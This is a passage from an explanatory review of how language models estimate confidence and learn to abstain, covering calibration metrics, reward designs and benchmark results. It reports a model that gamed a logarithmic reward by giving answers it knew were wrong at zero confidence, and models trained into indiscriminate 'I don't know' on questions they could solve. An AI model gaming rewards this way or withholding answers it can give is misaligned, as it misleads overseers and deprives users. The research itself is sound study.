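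AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once, and its confidence is always 1 on the first and always 0 on the second. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. A model can therefore score well by telling easy questions from hard ones. That helps it decide which questions to decline, but it also means that a test with many very easy and very hard questions will produce a higher AUROC than one with only moderately difficult questions.

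Mistakes in the answer key can lower AUROC. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, automatic grading initially marked 14 of DeepSeek's 100 answers wrong. On inspection, four of those answers were right and one question was disputed. When a model is confident in a right answer that is marked wrong, the result is counted as a confident error, so some published AUROCs probably understate how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

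An AUROC of 0.85 is therefore not an upper limit for every model and every set of questions. But the strongest results come from multiple-choice exams and popular trivia. None of them tests the conjecture on the cases that mainly concern Yona and colleagues, in which a model must produce a rare fact itself, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer still has to turn a confidence score into a decision. *Conformal abstention*, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, developed at Google DeepMind, chooses the threshold from a set of questions with known answers. The system answers only when the score, such as the number of matching samples, reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds answers and can only add errors. If the system wrongly answers k of the n calibration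 questions, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 5%, the system may answer at most four of them wrongly. The theorem guarantees that the probability that the system answers a new question *and* is wrong is at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets. This guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score will make the system abstain more.

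The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. A threshold set on trivia therefore carries no guarantee for medical questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that even a valid average can hide a high error rate on some questions. If half the questions are easy with a 2% error rate and half are hard with an 18% rate, the average is 10%. If users then ask hard questions 80% of the time, the average rises to almost 15%.

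The guaranteed figure is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. A system that answers 10 questions in 100 and gets five of them wrong therefore meets a 5% target, although half its answers are wrong. The error rate among released answers, called selective risk, is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it by removing a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes methods that control selective risk, including COIN, which sets the threshold using an upper confidence bound on that risk.

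These guarantees also depend on accurate grading. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a language model to grade a set of questions with long answers, and calculated that its grades might understate the true error rate by up to five percentage points, which is as large as the 5% target in the example above.

### Expressing uncertainty instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose a third option besides answering plainly and abstaining, called *faithful uncertainty*, in which the model words its answer to match its own uncertainty. This would let a model keep the right answers that a strict threshold discards. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, abstaining on all of them removes about 40 errors but also about 60 right answers. Hedging keeps those right answers and warns the reader that any of the 100 could be wrong.

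Researchers measure faithfulness by comparing a model's *intrinsic confidence* in an answer with the *decisiveness* of its wording. Intrinsic confidence is the share of repeated samples that don't contradict the answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the answer from its wording alone, as estimated by another language model. If a model says that someone was born in March, and four of ten further samples name other months, its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. "She was born in March" might have a decisiveness of 0.95, which is 0.35 higher than the model's confidence, while "I think it was March, but I'm not sure" might match it at 0.6. On a summary score where 0.5 means that wording is unrelated to confidence and 1 is perfect, current models typically get 0.5 to 0.7.

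Yona and colleagues think this goal is achievable even if the conjectured limit is real, because the model's words only have to match its own state, not the world. A faithful model can therefore be confidently wrong. If it repeats a popular misconception in every sample, it has to state that misconception firmly to be faithful.

They also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. Under that definition, a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate without making it right more often. Whether the reader is better off depends on what they can do with a doubtful answer. A historian can check a tentative date in an archive, but a dog owner can't safely act on a dose that has a 60% chance of being right. Abstaining is still the better response for the dog owner, so expressing uncertainty doesn't eliminate the loss of answers.

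Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without cluttering the whole response. This is reasonable, but they offer no data on what users would accept.

Others argue that models represent truth internally and that researchers only need better probes to read it, but the evidence is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task that asked for the last word of a passage. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the second figure to 0.85. So the model had the information, but a predictor trained on one kind of question didn't reliably detect it in another. High scores can also mislead, because right and wrong answers in a benchmark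 may differ in style. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares detectors that score above 0.85 with a baseline that uses only the text.

A model might also learn to hedge based on something other than its own uncertainty, such as how rare a name is. This hedging would look faithful on many tests, because models are less accurate about rare names.

There is some evidence that models can improve. Liu and colleagues report that frontier models largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully, but that two things consistently help: further training, and a system prompt telling the models they are good at judging their own uncertainty. After the training described in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and confident errors fell more than tenfold.

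A model's stated confidence can still depend on how someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded only the request for confidence; one version asked for the probability that the answer was *wrong*. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A system using that threshold would have released some of those answers under one wording and withheld them under another.

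## Can training teach a model when to abstain?

A model's confidence can often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so in principle a developer could train it to abstain when its confidence is low. The developer can train the model on examples of questions it should decline, or reward it for declining them. Both approaches readily make a model say "I don't know" more often, but it is harder to get the model to say so on the questions it should decline.

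### Labelling what a model doesn't know

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to produce the reference answer to every question, including questions about facts it never learned. Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that this teaches models to answer whether or not they know the answer. In their remedy, as summarised in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the developer first runs the model on the training questions to find those it gets wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model to express doubt on those questions, for example with "I don't know", and to answer the rest.

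The labels depend on how the developer tests the model. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question unknown only if all 256 were wrong. If a model gets a question right 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 samples is right, so the model will usually be trained to answer. Testing each question only once can cause the opposite error, because a question the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of being labelled unknown.

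The labels also become outdated, because they describe the model as it was before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 71% to 79% within 40 training steps. Any "I don't know" label on a problem the model had just learned to solve would then have been wrong, and further training on that label would have taught the model to withhold a correct answer. Labels made for one model don't fit another either, so the developer has to repeat the labelling for each new version.

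### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because the reward depends on the answer the model gives at that point in training. Wei and colleagues used a *ternary reward* of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and gives each one an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

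Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and eight samples contain two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions. The average reward is −1/8, so each abstention has an advantage of +1/8 and becomes more probable. If three answers are right and two are wrong, the average is +1/8 and abstaining becomes less probable. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on one question and discourage it on another, which a reward that treats abstentions as errors can't do.

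Wei and colleagues compared several kinds of training on four sets of factual questions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
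| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

With Llama, R-Tuning and the ternary reward led to abstention at almost the same rate, but only the ternary reward made the remaining answers more accurate than before training. With Qwen 2.5 7B, R-Tuning raised the share of answers that were right from 27% to 46%, but the model gave fewer than half as many right answers as before. The ternary reward raised that share to 59% and kept about four-fifths of the right answers.

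The ternary reward still leads to fewer correct answers. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, it answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% incorrectly after ternary training, compared with 52.2% and 47.7% after right-or-wrong training.

### Penalties in the prompt and in the reward

It would be much easier to tell a model the penalty for an error and let it adjust. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy*, testing 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed abstention and set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong under the 100-point penalty averages −9.1 points per question, whereas abstaining every time would score 0.

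The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher stated thresholds, so Mohamadi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. Their result could also reflect overconfidence, since a model that is almost certain of every answer, even the wrong ones, would keep answering despite the penalty.

*Reinforced Hesitation* uses a training reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Qwen3-1.7B was trained with this reward on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. The model therefore learned to abstain selectively,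 although having puzzles of two distinct difficulty levels makes this unusually easy to learn.

Competition mathematics has no such clean division. The team trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on it, and the trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping right answers depended on the size of the penalty, λ. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% of problems and right answers only from about 88.6% to 87.6%, which removed about five errors for each right answer lost. At λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but right answers fell to about 63%, a loss of about three right answers for each error removed, compared with no penalty. That can still be worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

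Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that received the penalty in its prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match the separate models.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried to make the ternary reward more sensitive to difficulty. If a share p̂ of a model's attempts at a question are right, they add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of abstaining on it. This strengthens the push towards abstaining when most attempts fail and towards answering when most succeed. The threshold between the two stays at p̂ = 0.5, because attempts receive an average reward of 2p̂ − 1 and the plain ternary reward already favours abstaining below that point.

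The gains were correspondingly small. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 question sets, about what chance would produce, and average accuracy was practically unchanged. Each result comes from a single training run. According to the abstract, TIAR scores best in five of six categories, but it had the best score outright on only one of the six sets reported in detail for Llama.

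### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right and leave the decision to abstain until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

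p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability p that its answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, and 0.40 if it states 100%. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also gains by finding answers more likely to be right.

The second property is easily lost, for example by replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score, which also favours honest confidence. An answer with probability p of being right then earns an expected reward of at most p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 when p is 0.5. Whenever p is below about 0.65, a model can do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0. In a toy task, a model trained with the logarithmic score learned to do this and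 ended with perfect calibration and no right answers. With the squared error, the model got 34.4% right and remained well calibrated.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the squared error being bounded, but the size of the squared error matters too. If it were doubled, it would still be bounded, but the best expected reward would become 2p² − p, and the trick would give a higher reward for any p below 0.5.

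Stated confidence lets a user choose a threshold for abstaining after training, which a model trained with one fixed penalty doesn't allow. Mohamadi and colleagues report that their ternary reward scored better on mathematics problems than confidence with a threshold whenever errors were penalised. They were testing their own method, but the result is plausible because a reward for the final decision trains the behaviour that the test measures.

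### The break-even penalty

With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, an attempt with probability p of success earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore pays when

λ < p/(1 − p),

which is Chow's rule rewritten as a penalty. Ideally, a model would apply this rule to each question separately. Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether training instead follows the model's average success rate.

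They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Before reinforcement learning, 70.1% of the model's attempts at the training problems were correct, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They then trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value and tested it on 500 new problems.

| Penalty for an error | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstention after training |
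|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems. At a penalty of 9.38, four times the break-even value, it abstained on nearly everything, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts, which a selective model would have kept answering. At low penalties, it kept answering most of the problems on which its success rate was too low to make an attempt worthwhile.

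So the model had learned to say "I don't know" indiscriminately. The same weights control that phrase on every problem, so an update that makes it more probable on a hard problem can also make it more probable on an easy one. At a penalty of 9.38, an average attempt earned about −2.1 points, and the many updates against answering outweighed the few in favour. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover directly only in other tasks, including a logic task in which an update on one problem initially changed the model's verdict on all the others by almost the same amount.

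The break-even value also explains a result that Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) obtained without using it in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one on medical multiple-choice questions, and varied the reward r for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining if p, the probability of being right, exceeds (1 + r)/2. Before training, Granite 2B got 47% of the questions right and Qwen3 4B got 68%.

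| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy at which answering pays | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped once the required accuracy exceeded its own accuracy of 47%. Qwen's accuracy stayed above the requirement throughout, and its abstention rate never jumped in this way. When abstaining earned 0, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right, well above its usual accuracy, so the two models were not merely following a habit at every setting. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

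### A race between improvement and silence

At a penalty of 2.93, the model trained by Bottman and Oblomkov should have stopped answering, because its initial accuracy of 70% was below the 75% at which answering earns more reward on average than abstaining. But it kept answering 94% of the problems, and its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, while it was still attempting most of them. At a penalty of 9.38, it needed 90% accuracy and had reached only 77–80% by the time it stopped attempting problems.

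They call this a race. Training makes attempts rarer while answering scores worse on average than abstaining, but each checked attempt also helps the model improve. If its accuracy passes the break-even point in time, the model keeps answering under a penalty that would otherwise have made it stop. Accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained, so the gain didn't come mainly from abstaining on hard problems.

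The logic task provides a better test of this explanation. The model chose between a certain reward and a riskier answer that a program could check. In a control condition, the risky answer was rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate, regardless of correctness. Of nine runs below break-even with real checking, five kept giving the risky answer, two were undecided and two stopped giving it. All nine runs with random rewards stopped giving it. Improvement during training can therefore keep a model giving an answer that at first earns less on average than the certain reward. Bottman and Oblomkov ran no such control for abstention, and they trained only one model at 2.93.

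The race might also explain an odd result from training Reinforced Hesitation. With λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it never came back down. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery as the model learning where to abstain, but the model may also have become accurate enough that answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

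If so, developers should start with a mild penalty and raise it as the model improves. In the logic task, models first trained under a generous payoff still chose the checkable answer on at least 67% of the relevant problems after the payoff became harsher. Models trained under the harsh payoff from the start fell to choosing it on between 4% and 15% of those problems before partly recovering.

### Training that can't find its way back

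GRPO trains a model on differences in reward within a group of samples. If the model attempts an answer only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight will contain an attempt. In the other 92%, every sample is an abstention with the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The opposite trap is just as real. On open-ended mathematics, Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training, so only about one group in 400 would have contained an abstention to reward. Jha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 46% to 66% without producing any abstentions. (The reward they used, −0.25, also favoured answering at any accuracy above 37.5%, so lack of examples may not be the whole explanation.)

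Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on some "I don't know" answers. Replacing a random 30% of reference answers with "I don't know" led to 35% right answers, 26% wrong answers and 39% abstentions. Replacing the answers to questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, did worse, with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% abstentions. They suspect that the second method's training data included too many abstentions, since about 60% of the model's answers were "I don't know" after that first stage.

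Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the training objective instead. They treat abstention as one kind of *fallback*, a safe action such as restoring a database or passing the task on. An ordinary reward of 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error proved very sensitive to c. In a maze task with one such method, a fallback reward of 0.1 made the program stop using the fallback, and any tested value from 0.3 upwards made it do nothing else. Their replacement maximises

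(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so the incentive to succeed grows as success becomes rarer. If a model succeeds with probability p whenever it tries, this objective is highest when the model always tries at p ≥ c and tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time below that. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.6, it tries half the time. The ordinary reward has the same threshold, but below it the model would never try. Occasional attempts produce some errors, but they can reveal during training that the model has improved.

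Arora and colleagues trained small Qwen models on mathematics using prompts that asked for one of five levels of caution, in words such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model got 79.1% wrong at the boldest level and 8.9% wrong at the most cautious. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At the most cautious level it therefore abstained on more than 70% of the problems, mostly in place of wrong answers. The model also wrote out its reasons, for example that it had found a mistake and couldn't repair it.

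This is the clearest case of a model learning selective abstention from rewards alone, and it contradicts the claim that models cannot learn it. But the models are small, and the questions have answers that a program can check. The result may not extend to questions about rare facts, which don't involve a long chain of reasoning in which a model can detect that it is not making progress.

### Training a separate judge of answers

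A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of the model's answers to release. The labels stay valid as long as the answering model stays the same. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

Their *selector* is a small set of extra weights for the same model. They sampled four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained the selector to predict which of the 8,000 answers matched the reference. Its only inputs are the question and the proposed answer. They calibrated its predictions on another 500 questions, and the system released an answer only if the predicted chance of success exceeded a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. The baseline was a filter that used the untrained model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions.

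The reinforcement learning experiments covered four variants, each trained three times. The variants differed in how many samples the method compared, whether each question appeared with several thresholds, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds. Scores follow Chow's rule at each threshold, so an abstention earns 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
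|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors in all three training runs. Almost all the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released two of 2,000 answers and the selector released about a fifth of them. At 0.65, they answered similar numbers of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. Giving the filter the selector's training labels made no difference, so the gain came from learning something new about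 the answers rather than from better calibration.

All four reinforcement learning variants scored far better than the model that had only the prompt, but none of the three design changes gave a consistent gain. Making the reward depend on the threshold, for example, helped in two runs and hurt in the third. Terven and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that if every sampled response is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. The twelve training runs took nearly 24 hours, compared with under two hours for the three selectors. These results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning, since each run used only 504 questions and other teams used different methods and more data.

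On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than abstaining on every question would have. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the filter, but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. At the 0.65 threshold, 45.7% of its released answers were wrong, and any error rate above 35% loses points.

Strict grading made the selector's score on NQ-Open look worse than it was. The grader accepted only answers that matched a listed reference, and a partial review found that 40 of 62 responses it had marked wrong were correct. With those corrections, the score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether the selector did worse than abstaining.

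### Abstaining part-way through an answer

A selector of this kind has to wait for a finished answer, which wastes computation when a long chain of thought has already gone wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the chance of success after every token and stops generating when that chance falls below a set value.

The estimator is a small probe that predicts from a model's activations whether its final answer will be right. It was trained on the model's completed solutions to problems, with every token labelled according to whether the final answer was right. If stopping is worth 0.3, because a person or a stronger model can take over, the system stops once the estimated chance of success drops below 0.3.

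They tested the method on two models and on mathematics problems from school to olympiad level. On the olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B normally got 43% right. When the system stopped on 90% of them, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best method that decided whether to stop before the solution began or at one fixed point. For the smaller Phi-3, the corresponding figures were 16%, 64% and 34%. But with this much stopping, Qwen would give only about nine right answers per 100 problems, instead of 43. The main comparisons leave out methods that judge the finished solution, which have more information but save no computation.

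The rule can stop too early, since a low chance of success may later rise. Suppose the current chance is 0.25, but the next few steps will show whether an approach works, and are equally likely to raise the chance to 0.5 or lower it to 0. Stopping immediately is worth 0.3. Waiting and then stopping only if the approach fails is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting, and their proof that the rule is optimal applies only to a model that already chooses the best possible continuation.

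### New subjects and lost answers

Marcus's experiment with even numbers suggested that training to abstain would work on familiar kinds of question and fail on others. Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2023, describing refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. Later results fall between these positions and depend on how far the new questions are from the old ones. Two methods have transferred to new questions, though neither test involved a large change of subject. Reinforced Hesitation transferred from one set of medical exam questions to another, and a probe that Davidov and colleagues trained on school mathematics worked almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on olympiad problems.

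Arora and colleagues tested their model further outside its training domain. They trained it on mathematics and tested it on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions from fields such as history and medicine, many of them unanswerable. As the researchers prompted the model to be more cautious, its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a standard model of the same size. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. However, it can reward indiscriminate caution. A model that declined every question would score 0.67 on a set where half are unanswerable.

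A tendency to abstain seems to transfer more easily than the right cut-off. The selector trained on TriviaQA still ranked NQ-Open answers better than the filter did, but it let through too many wrong ones. Rescaling on a few hundred labelled questions from the new subject could probably correct this, but without them a developer can't reliably tell that the right cut-off has changed.

A cut-off that is too strict makes a model abstain too often, and a simple check is to retry the questions it declined. In Reinforced Hesitation, when the puzzle-solving model trained at λ = 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues gave it the same puzzle again, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model could therefore solve many of the puzzles it had declined, and its "I don't know" reflected one failed attempt more than a lasting inability.

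## How often do current models abstain when they should?

Most of those training results come from small models, and commercial chatbots may behave quite differently. The most detailed figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions run by the company Artificial Analysis. When one leading model can't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining more than half the time, while another does so about 4% of the time.

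### Two ways to count an error

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on language models writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards any that are ambiguous or too easy. For example, when a question about a contract-law case had several possible answers, the program added the court and the year.

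Models answer without a search engine or documents to consult. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and warns that a wrong answer is worse than none. A separate language model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure as not attempted.

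If a model gives c right, p partly right and i wrong answers and declines a questions, then

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The net score deducts one point for an error, so by Chow's rule answering pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them. It is not the share of answers that are wrong. Take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30, and compare it with two variants:

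| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 25% | 14% |
| Learns 20 of the answers it lacked | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 50% | 11% |
| Declines 20 questions it had got right | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 17% | 20% |

All three models make the same ten errors. The second is clearly better than the original and the third clearly worse, yet the second has the highest hallucination rate and the third the lowest. A low hallucination rate is therefore a good sign only when accuracy is also high.

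### From November 2025 to December 2026

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

The table gives results per 100 questions from the launch and later versions of the leaderboard. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded ones, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

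| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Launch | 36 | 31 | 5 | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | Launch | 39 | 39 | just above 0 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Launch | 16 | 22 | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Launch | 39 | 49 | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before 1.1 | 56 | 40 | 16 | about 90% | 42% |
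| GPT-5.5 | Before 1.1 | 57 | 37 | 20 | about 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before 1.1 | 55 | 22 | 33 | about 50% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 67 | about 57% | 13% |

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, less than a third of GPT-5's. Haiku declined far more questions than GPT-5, but this only compensated for its having far less knowledge. When Haiku did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, so a user who trusted its answers because of its low hallucination rate would have been misled.

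The two Gemini models are a better example of selective abstention. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, their accuracy was nearly identical, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. Losing one right answer to remove 18 errors is a much better trade-off than the simulation by Yona and colleagues would suggest. However, the first errors a model removes are probably the easiest to catch, because its least confident answers are mostly wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have known more than its predecessor. If so, it withheld more right answers than the small difference in accuracy suggests.

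Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in December 2026. It missed 21 of every 100 questions and answered about 12 of those wrongly, so it declined or only partly answered fewer than half of the questions it couldn't get right. Still, only about one in eight of its answers was wrong, because it answered so many questions correctly. Its two next-highest reasoning settings had accuracies of 78% and 77% and net scores of 65 and 64, or about 13 wrong answers per 100 questions each. More reasoning seems to have added right answers without adding wrong ones.

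### What does a 4% rate mean?

Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. These low rates could reflect good judgement or a habit of declining nearly everything, and the number of questions each model gets right would help show which.

Neither Gemini model is among the top three by net score, so each scored at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, a model with that score can have an accuracy of at most about 66%, well below Fable's. At 60% accuracy, a 4% rate would mean 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, or less than 3% of the model's answers. At 5% accuracy, it would mean 3.8 wrong answers, or 43% of the few answers the model gave. The Gemini 4 models are probably much closer to 60% accuracy, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55% of the older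 questions right.

If so, whether Fable or Carbon abstains better depends on the cost of an error. Fable wins when an error costs one point. When an error costs three, Fable's score falls to about 43, and Carbon would beat it with any accuracy above about 49%. At nine points per error, Fable would score below zero and do worse than a model that never answered. (The test doesn't state any of these penalties, and either model might answer differently if it did.)

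For very small models, a low rate more likely comes from declining almost every question. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. A model that size can't store many obscure facts, so it must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* describes how the company added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded a small model for abstaining on questions beyond its reliable knowledge. According to the model card reproduced in Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, accuracy rose from 7.3% in the previous version to 8.7%, and the hallucination rate fell from 93% to 37%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 86 to 33 per 100 questions. Other changes to the model may have contributed to this improvement, and about four-fifths of the answers it still gave were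 wrong. If LFM3-1.7B also gets about 9% of questions right, its 8% hallucination rate means that it declines about 84 questions in 100 and gets nearly half of its remaining answers wrong.

Results of this kind don't show whether models abstain too often, because the models never have to answer the questions they declined. Artificial Analysis could measure this by telling Carbon and the small models to make their best guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, and counting the extra right answers.

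### Changes in versions, settings and scoring

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result, so the rise from the launch leader's 5 to Fable's 67 probably understates the progress. The grader has also changed, from Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch to GPT-5.6 Luna.

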